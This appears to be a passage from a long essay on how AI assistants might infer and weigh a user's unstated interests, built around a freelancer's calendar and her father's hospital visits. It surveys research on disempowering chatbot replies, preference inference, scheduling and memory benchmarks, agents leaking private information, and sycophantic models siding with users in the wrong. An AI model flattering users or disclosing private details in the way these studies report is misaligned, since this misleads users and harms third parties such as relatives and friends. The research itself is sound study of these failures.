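| Value judgment | Above average | Below average |
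| Action | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings from people who had acted on bad advice or taken on judgments that weren't their own are partly a result of how the researchers found these cases. They often recognised them by the user's regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets sending a message is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The ratings may therefore not show that people generally notice when this has happened to them.

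The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling. Most of these people still held the beliefs when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain. Asking for ratings more often wouldn't help, because a person can't report a mistake she hasn't noticed. The informed-preference view handles these cases best, since it discounts approval that depends on a false belief.

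The high ratings for conversations with only the potential for distortion are harder to interpret. If Dana regularly let her assistant decide what to tell her father, Sharma and colleagues would count that as potential distortion of her actions, even if every message expressed what she meant. They accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Some people may also want this help because they know they are bad at writing difficult messages.

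The study has other limits. The ratings come from people who chose to give them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies. Over 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of the human ones, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's preference models, which are trained on human preferences. Picking from more replies didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. The raw ratings might suggest that the preference model would favour disempowering replies, but it didn't on these artificial prompts. It did, however, often pass over better replies.

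Experiments that follow people over time would be more informative than any ratings. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing.

### The defence of choice data

Someone who favours learning from choices can accept most of these findings and still doubt that asking people would work better. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) criticises feeds that rely on engagement, but it also warns against simply replacing behaviour with what people say they prefer. People often know they like one dish better than another without knowing why. The article recommends using self-reports alongside behaviour.

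Asking more questions doesn't always help either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted from a feed. The participants added new preferences as they talked and approved the resulting description, but they didn't prefer the feed built from it to a simpler one. The researchers had collected preferences without learning which ones mattered most. Behaviour can supply some of that information, because people with limited time have to choose between the things they want.

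Surveys also have more familiar problems. People may give the answer that makes them look good, and they get tired. Milli and colleagues admit this fatigue may have affected their participants, who had to judge twenty tweets. On most platforms, very few users answer surveys, whereas all users leave a record of their behaviour.

Regret isn't proof of harm. A woman who sends a breakup message that Claude drafted may regret it the same night and be grateful for it a year later. People can also wish they did less of something that benefits them. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, more than half of participants thought they used their phones too much, but only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

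The most persuasive evidence against relying on clicks also comes from choices. People chose to set time limits and were willing to pay to keep them, and the students in Bursztyn's experiment put a price on everyone leaving. Over a long enough period, behaviour and stated preferences may agree. Milli and colleagues report that, according to experts from seven platforms, using survey answers in a ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. A company that tracked behaviour for months rather than minutes might learn much of what it would learn from a survey.

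When a person's choices conflict, it can be hard to tell which is better evidence of what is good for them. If Dana sets her calendar on Sunday to refuse calls after nine, she might still accept a client's call at 9:30 on Wednesday. People often set such limits because they expect to be tempted, which is a reason to treat Sunday's choice as the better evidence. But she may have accepted the call because the client had just told her he was leaving the country on Thursday, and her calendar would look the same either way.

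## Can an assistant know interests that nobody has stated? Evidence from scheduling assistants

A longer record of Dana's evenings might not explain why she took the call at 9:30. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It proves that even this observer can't separate the person's goals from their mistakes without first assuming something about the person.

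### Goals and mistakes

What someone does depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions, with all her habits, biases and lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process of turning wants into actions the planner. If R stands for her goals, p for her planner and π for her behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to say what they are. Suppose Dana's calendar contains these two lines:

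- Thursday, 7 pm: hospital with Dad (cancelled)
- Thursday, 7 pm: client call (accepted)

At least four accounts of Dana fit them.

| Dana's goals | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Clients matter more to her than hospital visits | She picks the better option |
| Hospital visits matter more to her than clients | She gives in to whoever is pressing her |
| Hospital visits matter more to her than clients | She always picks the worse option |
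| She has no goals | She follows fixed habits |

Most people would consider only the first two, but anyone determined to defend one of the others could adjust it to fit whatever Dana does next. The proof is that, for any set of goals, we can imagine a planner that ignores them and produces exactly the recorded behaviour.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate a person's goals and planner, and find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. An account in which Dana wants the opposite and always chooses badly is about as simple as one in which she chooses well, because reversing both her goals and her planner takes only two minus signs. An account in which she has no goals is about as simple as any that fits, since the program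 only has to describe what she does. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account would be longer because it would also have to specify how forgetful she is and how much pressure makes her give in.

The result applies to what Dana types as well as what she does, because typing is also an action. Her request for six calls is evidence of what she wants only if people usually mean what they say.

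### Assumptions that make inference possible

People read each other's motives every day and often agree about them. If Dana apologises to her father after cancelling a visit, almost anyone would conclude that she cares about the visits. People who conclude this are assuming that people tend to apologise for things they regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include ideas about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake.

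Assistance games usually assume that people's mistakes are random, which works badly when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose again that Dana has cancelled three hospital visits this year to take client calls, and that her assistant starts with a 50% probability that she ranks the calls above the visits. If it assumes that she picks the option she ranks higher 80% of the time, the three cancellations raise that probability to more than 98%. If it instead assumes that she forgets 70% of her visits, takes the call whenever she has forgotten, and otherwise chooses as before, the same cancellations raise the probability to only about 65%.

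An assistant could also look at how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he has the better hand. She takes the same action for different reasons. Dana's assistant can't read her thoughts, but it may be able to see whether she opened her father's message before she accepted the call.

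An assistant built on a language model has learned many normative assumptions from human writing, so the proof doesn't mean it will fail to understand Dana. But its guesses about her will depend partly on other people's ideas of what is normal, which vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. One assistant might treat the cancelled visit as a busy woman's sensible choice and another might treat it as a lapse, depending on whose writing each was trained on.

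### Learning priorities from a year of meetings

For more than thirty years, programmers have been trying to build calendars that learn. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes at MIT and Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon developed assistants that learned people's scheduling habits from their past meetings. In the 2000s, SRI International's PTIME learned from its users' choices between possible schedules.

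Language models have made it much easier to tell a calendar what to do. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o mini that carried out all 20 test commands in English and between 13 and 18 of 20 in five other languages. But the assistant asks the user for any missing detail, so it never has to work out which meeting matters more to her.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that harder skill in *PEARL*. They created ten imaginary people in two imaginary organisations and gave each of them a year of meetings. At 104 points in each person's year, or 1,040 in all, several events overlapped and a model had to accept exactly one. The model could see the organisation chart, details of the events and up to 20 of the person's earlier decisions, but not the rules that determined the right answer. To succeed, it had to work out those rules as the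 year went on.

The table shows some of the results with five overlapping events, where random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. The last column compares the final quarter of the year with the first.

| Model | Wrong choices over the year | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | Fell by 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | Fell by 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | Fell by 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | Rose by 3% |
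| Qwen3-4B after PEARL training | 12% | Fell by 76% |

Without special training, the models did far better than chance but learned very little. Showing them more past decisions didn't reliably help. But many of their mistakes were near misses. When Li and colleagues asked for a full ranking, GPT-5 put the right event, on average, less than one place from the top.

The PEARL training method gives a small model a notebook with room for ten short rules about the user. The model earns rewards for choosing the right event, ranking it highly and using the notebook. Using the notebook earns more early in the year, and ranking earns more later. The notebook alone cut the small model's error rate only from 45% to 41%. Ordinary training on correct decisions cut it to 27%, and PEARL cut it to 12%.

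This is a large improvement, but Li and colleagues trained the model on calendars from the same generator that produced the test. The model may have learned what sort of rules the generator uses, which would help it much less with a real person. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so the error rates in the table may be out of date.

A better score still wouldn't show that a model understood anyone's wider interests, because the right answers are based on workplace roles. Li and colleagues interviewed people in research and technology jobs and used the interviews to set priorities for each role, such as meeting deadlines or managing staff. In one example, a PhD student has to choose between five events. Checking the lab's imaging equipment is the right answer, and a résumé-writing workshop ranks last. That ranking is a reasonable guess about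 what matters to the lab, but the workshop may be the student's most important event that week if he has secretly decided to leave academia.

Some cases do involve life outside work. In one, a doctor's appointment overlaps with a meeting about a moderately serious technical fault. GPT-5 chose the appointment, but Qwen3-32B chose the meeting, on the grounds that the user's absence could slow the repair and that people can generally reschedule medical visits. Li and colleagues count this as an error because a colleague could attend the meeting in the user's place, but nobody else can see the doctor for her. The mistake could easily go unnoticed, since the other people at the meeting would be pleased that she came.

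Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out tiredness, stress and personal relationships, and the hard version of Dana's case depends on factors like these. A model that scored perfectly on their test might still book the Thursday call because it had learned that freelancers put paying clients first.

### When an assistant's memories conflict

A personal agent that has worked for someone for months will have notes about her from many sources, and some of them will disagree. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, studied what newer models do with such notes. They wrote 541 cases about 40 invented people. In each one, a model receives a set of memories and an ordinary request that leaves out whatever it would need to reconcile them. The conflicts are of three kinds:

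- **Context.** Greg, who works in the fire season, seems to drink only at weekends. In fact he checks whether he is on duty the next day, so he turned down drinks on a Friday before an early start and accepted one on a Wednesday before a day off.
- **Repeated changes.** Ethan, who is retired, starts recording everything he spends and gives up after three weeks. He tries again and lasts two weeks, and then ten days.
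- **Sources.** Selene wants a weekly plan that fits in her dialysis, clinical trial visits and bookkeeping appointments, but her assistant's memories disagree about which days she has dialysis.

Selene says Tuesday and Thursday mornings would suit her. A research coordinator reports that Selene has had dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for six months, and her sister has noticed her coming home exhausted on those evenings. Yet Selene books clients on Mondays and Wednesdays as if she had no treatment then. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may combine these accounts into a neat timetable that nobody could follow, with treatment on one set of days and recovery on another. The assistant should point out the conflict and confirm the days with Selene or the clinic before it plans anything else.

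Five models were tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two other models marked their replies out of 20. The best model averaged less than 15. The models were better at noticing a conflict than at adjusting their confidence to it or asking a useful question. The gap was widest for people like Ethan, whose behaviour keeps changing. In these cases the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for sticking to the facts in memory but only about 0.7 for asking a useful question. A model could correctly report that someone had given up a routine three times and still recommend the routine as if it would last.

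In one case close to the question of unstated interests, Avery wants to divide the week between user research, voluntary work on public transport and jobs around the apartment. The assistant's memories show that Avery puts effort into whatever has personal meaning, whether at work or at home. Avery rushed a report for a client but laboured over a spreadsheet of a roommate's budget. The assistant therefore can't assume that the paid work should get the best hours. It can infer that relationships matter to Avery, but not whether this week's jobs in the apartment involve the roommate.

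Yang and colleagues also tested four systems that extract memories from conversations. The best kept everything needed to recognise the conflict in 92% of cases, and the worst in 46%. Losing one side of a conflict is especially risky because the remaining notes look consistent. If Dana's assistant stored her blank calendar but lost the message to her father, nothing in its memory would suggest that she was busy on Thursday.

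Simple rules, such as trusting the latest memory or the majority, didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues had more success when they made a model decide, before writing a reply, what sort of reply the evidence justified, such as committing to an answer or suggesting a trial that would be easy to reverse. All three models they tried this with became better at matching their advice to the evidence.

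These scores don't show how often real assistants go wrong. Yang and colleagues designed every case so that the memories couldn't settle it, whereas a real assistant can often look up the answer. They also gave marks for asking questions and being cautious, so a model that guessed sensibly would lose marks even if the user would have been happy with the guess.

### Inferring motives from a computer screen

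Some researchers want assistants to learn why people do things as well as what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days and describes what the person is doing. A language model looks for patterns and tensions among each day's observations and suggests motives that could explain them. It then compares the suggestions from different days to find motives that recur.

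The same behavior can be explained by more than one motive. If a researcher spends her day on administrative tasks and has also volunteered for extra duties, the system may conclude that she takes on too much. If she also has several important tasks unfinished, it may conclude that she is doing paperwork to avoid them. One explanation is about her goals and the other is about a failure to pursue them, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

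Nine people used the system and rated its inferences, along with statements from an earlier system that stays closer to the facts. The earlier system reported that one participant used a particular timer website when he worked. The new one inferred that he turned to productivity tools only after his tasks had piled up. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the inferred motives 1.17 on average for revealing something important about who they were, and the factual statements −0.37. For accuracy, the motives averaged 1.30 and the factual statements 1.72. That difference could be due to chance, but a real loss of accuracy could also be hard to detect with so few people.

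Twelve other people rated actions an agent could take for them. They thought proposals based on the inferred motives met their underlying needs better than proposals based only on the task (4.60 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale). They found both kinds equally useful in the short term. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about them.

These ratings are encouraging, but people aren't always good judges of descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality sketch, and they rated it as very accurate. Zhao and colleagues compared the inferred motives with facts about the same person. A stricter test would mix in motives inferred about somebody else. Zhao and colleagues also collected ratings of proposals, which don't show whether people were better off after an agent acted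 on the proposals.

The mistakes participants found are at least as informative as the ratings. The system presented the time one researcher spent cooking with friends as a problem because it was in tension with his work. He agreed about the tension but saw nothing wrong with it, although he briefly wondered whether he cooked too much. His computer use could show that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that research ought to win, so that assumption must have come from the model. Another participant rejected the system's conclusion that she booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work. An assistant that made the same mistake about Dana could classify her Tuesday dinners as a way of avoiding clients.

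Other errors came from observing people too briefly. One student used the system during her spring break and didn't recognise her usual self in several of the results. More data would help with that, but the system couldn't have learned from any amount of data whether the cook should spend more time on research.

### The cost of knowing

An assistant that can read about Dana's father can also tell other people about him. Researchers who study this risk often use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. By those norms, it is appropriate to tell Dana's brother about the hospital, but not to tell her client.

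In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 AI agents everyday tasks involving calendars, messages and shopping lists, with nobody trying to trick them into revealing anything. In one task, a user asks the agent to send the office supplies list to a colleague, and it sends some of her personal shopping too. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of cases. Goel and Gurevych had searched for situations likely to cause such mistakes, so this figure is a poor guide to how often they happen in ordinary use. Among agents that completed most of their tasks, the rate ranged from 14% to 98% of the cases they attempted, so an agent can be capable without often disclosing things it shouldn't.

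The risk that an agent will reveal something private grows with the number of tasks it does. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) tested six models on series of about six related tasks. The models kept private facts private in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole series. If an agent has a 90% chance of avoiding a lapse in each task, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 53% chance of completing six tasks without one. In an earlier pilot study, an agent planning a family reunion sent out an itinerary that revealed relatives' health needs and a separation.

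Leaving out the private fact isn't always enough, because the recipient may be able to work it out from the rest of the message. Suppose Dana's client knows that her father has been ill. If her assistant writes that she can't talk on Thursday because visiting hours end at eight, the client will probably guess that her father is in the hospital, even though the message doesn't mention him.

Staab and colleagues reduced these failures by making the agent plan before it acts. The agent considers who will receive each piece of information, what they already know and what they could deduce, and then reveals as little as the task allows. Planning raised the share of series without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, whereas instructing the models to protect privacy made little difference. The agent can also check with the user when unsure, but then she has to do some of the work she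 wanted to hand over.

Inferred motives create a further risk because the user may never have told anyone about them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company could use them for surveillance or persuasion, and that some people will dislike having a program understand them so well. An employer who obtained the assistant's conclusions about Dana might learn that she gives in when people press her, which her calendar alone would not show.

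Protecting Dana's interests can therefore put her father's at risk. The assistant has to know about the hospital to protect Thursday evening, but the more it knows, the more it can reveal, including facts about her father's health that he shared only with her. One precaution would be to let the part of the assistant that writes to clients see only that Thursday evening is taken. But if a client then pressed for that evening, this part couldn't tell whether Dana had a hospital visit or something easier to move, such as a haircut.

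## Do time, relationships and unpaid obligations count as the user's own interests?

Suppose an AI assistant has to move either Dana's haircut or her visit to her father in hospital. Missing the haircut would affect hardly anyone else, but missing the visit would hurt her father. The assistant needs to know whether each appointment involves Dana's own interest, someone else's claim on her, or both, because that affects who can give it up. Dana can skip the haircut if she likes, but if she promised her father she would visit, only he can release her from that promise.

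### Time

Dana needs time for whatever she wants to do with her life, so her time is as clearly her own interest as her health and money, which Feinberg called welfare interests. It is harder to say how much time she has, because everyone gets 168 hours a week and two people can have equally full calendars for very different reasons.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin and his co-authors devised a measure for this, which they later developed in their book *Discretionary Time* (2008). Most time-use studies add up the hours people spend on paid work, housework and personal care, and treat whatever is left as spare time. On the website of AIFS, the Australian Institute of Family Studies, Goodin objects that this lumps together people who work long hours because they have to and people who choose to. His measure subtracts only the hours a person can't avoid:

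Discretionary time = 168 − necessary paid work − necessary housework − necessary personal care

Necessary paid work is the time someone needs to earn an income at the poverty line. Necessary housework (including childcare) and necessary personal care (including sleep) are the least time needed to keep a household at a minimally acceptable standard.

Suppose Dana lives alone, earns $25 an hour and would need $500 a week to reach the poverty line. Rosa is raising two children alone, earns $20 an hour and would need $700 a week. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

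| Hours a week | Dana spends | Dana must spend | Rosa spends | Rosa must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 55 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Housework and childcare | 13 | 8 | 33 | 25 |
| Personal care | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Left over | 30 | 80 | 30 | 48 |

Both women have 30 hours of leisure, but Dana has 80 discretionary hours and Rosa has 48. The Parliament of Australia's *Who's really time poor* reports a similar gap, with lone mothers having 27 fewer discretionary hours a week than people in childless couples where both partners work. Ordinary time-use studies miss this difference.

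An assistant with access only to the two women's calendars would treat them alike. If it suggested an evening off, Dana could take it and earn a little less. Rosa would fall below the poverty line if she lost more than five hours' pay a week, so an assistant would help her more by finding cheaper childcare or a better-paid shift.

Goodin and his co-authors call the time pressure that people like Dana feel "a consequence of choice rather than necessity". That is too hard on her, because a freelancer who turned away two thirds of her work might soon lose the rest, and the poverty line doesn't account for a mortgage she has already signed. Oddly, Goodin's measure also seems to count Thursday evening at her father's bedside as discretionary, just like an evening of television, because he isn't part of her household. The measure shows how free Dana is from earning and housekeeping, but it leaves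 out her obligations to other people.

### Evidence from shift work

People also have an interest in knowing in advance which hours they will have to themselves. The best evidence comes from shops and restaurants, where managers and scheduling software decide when people work.

Between November 2015 and August 2016, the clothing retailer Gap let researchers test steadier schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers randomly assigned 19 stores to adopt the new practices and 9 to a control group (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018, *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*). Managers in the 19 stores tried to give people the same shifts every week and to offer a core group at least 20 hours. Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.

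*Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that before the experiment, 56% of fathers and 39% of mothers said their Gap schedule had made them cancel something important to their child in the previous three months. The new scheduling practices improved people's ratings of their sleep by 6% to 8%. The evidence on stress and money worries was mixed, although Evidence for Action's *Counting the Drawer, or Counting Sheep?* reports less stress among parents and people with a second job. Gap had just given all its American stores two weeks' notice of shifts and abolished on-call work, so the control stores weren't typical of the industry and the experiment measured only the effect of the further changes.

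Steadier hours also benefited the company. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed analysis, estimates that sales rose by 3.3% and the use of labour fell by 1.8%. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which kept changing deliveries and promotions at short notice. One store spent 70 hours preparing for an executive's visit that never happened. Gap's scheduling software did not account for the disruption these changes caused. A personal assistant could make the same mistake if it counted the hour a call takes but not the trouble of rearranging an evening at the last minute.

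Seattle tried to get similar results by law. Since 2017, large retail and restaurant employers there have had to give two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra for late changes. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before and after the law took effect, and compared them with people who worked for the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. These are the estimated effects after two years, in percentage points:

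| Share of workers who | Effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Had at least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| Slept well or very well | +11 |
| Were very or pretty happy | +7 |
| Had at least one material hardship, such as going hungry | −10 |
| Were often distressed | No significant effect |

The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. They had little data from before the law, so they couldn't check whether trends in Seattle already differed from those elsewhere. The effects were weaker when they compared Seattle workers with workers just outside the city. They also estimated that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of good sleepers from 31% to 80%. The law removed only half of one kind on average, so this estimate extends far beyond anything they observed and deserves little weight.

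Better sleep is the most consistent finding. Schneider and Harknett (2026), in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, reviewed nine studies of such laws and found only one other that covered wellbeing. That study followed a small group of parents in Emeryville, California, who had less trouble sleeping after a similar law took effect, but their mood did not improve.

Unlike Dana, the workers in these studies didn't choose their own hours. But if her clients can claim any blank evening at a day's notice, her week starts to resemble an on-call shift, and an assistant that accepts every request will make this worse. The studies are a reason for the assistant to offer clients fixed slots and to tell Dana about changes early.

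None of this shows which hours a particular person would like to keep. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) wanted to build that information into scheduling software by having shift workers create models of their own wellbeing. In 25 interviews, workers used a web tool to rank options or choose between pairs of them. Some options were shifts that differed in day, starting time and length. Others were descriptions of colleagues, so that workers could say what makes a schedule fair. A colleague might be very reliable, have many years at the company, or have received fewer hours because of childcare or medical needs.

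The workers said the process gave them a sense of empowerment, though 25 interviews can't show whether the resulting schedules would make anyone better off. The study is still useful because it separates a worker's own interests, such as her preference for mornings, from what workers owe each other. Her preference doesn't determine how much a colleague's childcare should count when both want the same morning.

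### Relationships

Dana's friend has as much of a stake in their Tuesday dinners as Dana does. If they quarrel because Dana has cancelled twice, she may ask her AI assistant whether her friend is overreacting, but the assistant has only Dana's account.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

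The researchers then ran three experiments with American participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of live chat. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

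| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing a conflict meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. The effect was no weaker when replies had a neutral tone or were labelled as AI-generated. Part of the explanation may be that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

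Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their view. An assistant that learned from Dana's ratings would tell her that her friend was overreacting.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in willingness to apologise came from flattery reducing it and how much from criticism increasing it. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what happened to the relationship. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so the critical model may have persuaded some participants to apologise when they had nothing to apologise for.

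So the results support an assistant that mentions the two cancelled dinners and asks how they might have looked to Dana's friend. This serves Dana's interest, since she can hardly judge the friendship well after hearing only her own side of it. The results don't support an assistant that always pushes for reconciliation, because some friendships are bad for people and Dana may be right to let this one go. Stanford's summary (2026) also quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills they need in difficult social situations.

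If Dana has treated the friend badly, the friend has a claim to an apology from Dana. But she can't demand that Dana's assistant plead her case, although she could fairly object if it misrepresented her.

### Sympathy and commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment, and Dana might keep her promise to visit her father in hospital out of either. Sympathy is concern for someone else that directly affects one's own welfare. If the thought of her father alone in hospital makes Dana miserable, she will feel better for going, and Sen considered such action egoistic in an important sense. Commitment can lead someone to choose what she expects to be worse for her. Dana may find hospitals unbearable and know that she would soon forget her father's disappointment, but go because she said she would.

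Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he replies. The second boy can't see the problem, since the first got the apple he would have chosen. But if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of commitment to good manners rather than sympathy, he does lose when the second boy takes the large one. Both boys could truthfully say that he "prefers" the small apple, but that wouldn't show what he has at stake.

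Economists usually give each person a single preference ranking and use it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage in which Sen doubts that one ranking can do all four and says that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

An assistance game also uses one ranking, which doesn't record why Dana would rather visit her father than take the call. Suppose her brother offers to go instead. If she was going out of sympathy, his offer may solve the problem, because their father will have company. If she was going because she had promised to, she still has to ask her father whether he minds.

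*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) introduces a debate about how far the idea of commitment extends. One contributor, the philosopher Philip Pettit, found it hard to see how anyone could act on a goal that wasn't in some sense her own. He might say that if Dana deliberately goes to the hospital, then going is one of her goals. Sen replied with the case of a passenger in a window seat. The man beside her asks her to pull down the blind so that he can play a computer game she thinks silly. She does it because she is following a rule about letting other people get on with their lives, not because she has adopted the goal of helping him play.

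For an assistant's purposes, Pettit and Sen disagree less than they seem to. Both could agree that Dana's commitment is hers, in that it expresses what she stands for, and that keeping it may lower her welfare. Sen later accounted for such aims by distinguishing agency from wellbeing.

### If Dana decides to break her promise

An assistant could treat the promise as one of Dana's preferences, as part of what is good for her, or as her father's claim on her. As long as she means to keep it, all three views lead the assistant to protect Thursday. The table shows what happens if Dana or her father has second thoughts.

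| The promise is | Dana decides to break it | Her father releases her from it |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference | There is no longer a reason to go | She goes if she still wants to |
| Part of her good | Going may still be better for her | Going may still be better for her |
| Her father's claim | She still owes him the visit | She no longer owes him the visit |

Suppose Dana reads the reminder on Monday and chooses the client. Under the first treatment, the assistant books the call and has nothing more to do, because her father's evening counted only as far as she cared about it.

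On the second view, the assistant might say that she has regretted missed visits before, and look for another time when she could see her father. But she can make up for a loss to her own good in other ways. If the fee paid for a week's holiday that she badly needed, breaking the promise might be better for her overall. And if visiting her father always left her miserable, the assistant might have no reason to mention him.

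Dana's promise to her father still binds her after she changes her mind. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a promise gives someone an assurance they want, and that whoever made the promise must normally keep it unless that person releases them from it. Dana's father may have told his neighbour not to come on Thursday because his daughter would be there. So the assistant has a reason to suggest that she tell him on Monday, while he can still ask the neighbour, and to offer to draft the message.

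Dana owes him that message because he is relying on her, not because she wants to send it or would feel guilty if she didn't. The third treatment explains this best. The second can reach the same advice, but only if letting him down happens to be bad for Dana, and then the assistant is protecting her when it should be protecting him.

However, her father's claim is on Dana, not on her software. A secretary who knows his employer has made a promise doesn't have to keep it for her. So the assistant can recognise the claim without enforcing it, and under all three treatments it can book the call once she has decided. The visit is therefore something her father has a claim to, and it is also one of Dana's own interests if she cares about him or about keeping her word.

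Favours create less definite obligations. If the friend from Tuesdays watered Dana's plants for a month, Dana owes her something, but neither has said what or when. The friend couldn't insist on any particular evening, though she could reasonably feel used if Dana never helped her in return. An assistant would be wrong to put a repayment date in the calendar, or to decline the friend's request for help with a move because Dana had a chance of paid work that day.

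### Duties that other people assign

Dana took on her obligation by making a promise, but many unpaid obligations come from what other people expect of a daughter, a wife or a mother. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that women do about three quarters of the world's unpaid care work. An assistant can learn this unequal division from its users' past behaviour, as the product did when it kept Thursday free for Dana but not for her brother.

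An assistant could add to the imbalance with no opinion about daughters at all. Suppose Dana's father needs ten lifts to the hospital, and a family's shared assistant asks one of his children and then, if necessary, the other. From past requests it has learned that Dana says yes 90% of the time and her brother 40%. These are the results to expect if it always asks the likelier child first, and if it takes turns:

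| Who the assistant asks first | Lifts from Dana | Lifts from her brother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Dana | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Each of them half the time | 7.2 | 2.2 | 9.4 |

Their father gets the same number of lifts either way. Asking Dana first saves a few messages, but she makes almost two extra trips. Those trips go into her record as further evidence that she is the one to ask.

Rules meant to protect workers' time can affect women and men differently. Schneider and Harknett's review includes a study of Oregon's scheduling law. In some of the study's models, women's employment and hours fell in the affected shops while men's rose. One suggested reason is that managers expected men to be more reliable under the new rules. The study found no overall loss of jobs or hours, so an average would have hidden the difference.

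An assistant that stays out of family duties and deals only with what its user asks for also takes a side. Paid work gets onto a calendar because clients send invitations, but care often doesn't, as when Dana promised her Thursday in a message. An assistant that treats every blank hour as free gives paid work priority, and whoever does the unpaid work has to fit it into the remaining time or leave it undone. Goodin's measure at least counts housework and childcare as work that somebody has to do, and Lee's workers could say that hours lost to childcare mattered.

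An assistant can count the hours that care takes without deciding who ought to provide it. It can treat Dana's Thursday as occupied because she promised it to her father, not because she is his daughter. If she hasn't promised to help, it can tell her that the hospital is looking for someone to drive him home, without assuming that she will. Designers can test for bias by changing only the user's sex. If the assistant reminds Dana about a visit after she messages her father, it should also remind her brother if he sends the same message.

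This test wouldn't catch everything, since Dana and her brother don't send the same messages. She may have promised more because everyone has always expected more of her, and her willingness could be an adaptive preference. Either way, an assistant can tell her that she has made eight of the last ten visits, which is a fact about her own time, and she can decide whether to ring her brother. If the assistant added that the arrangement was unfair, it would be judging a family it knows mainly from their messages, and Dana may have wanted to make every one of those visits.

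## When may an assistant act on an interest the user has not stated?

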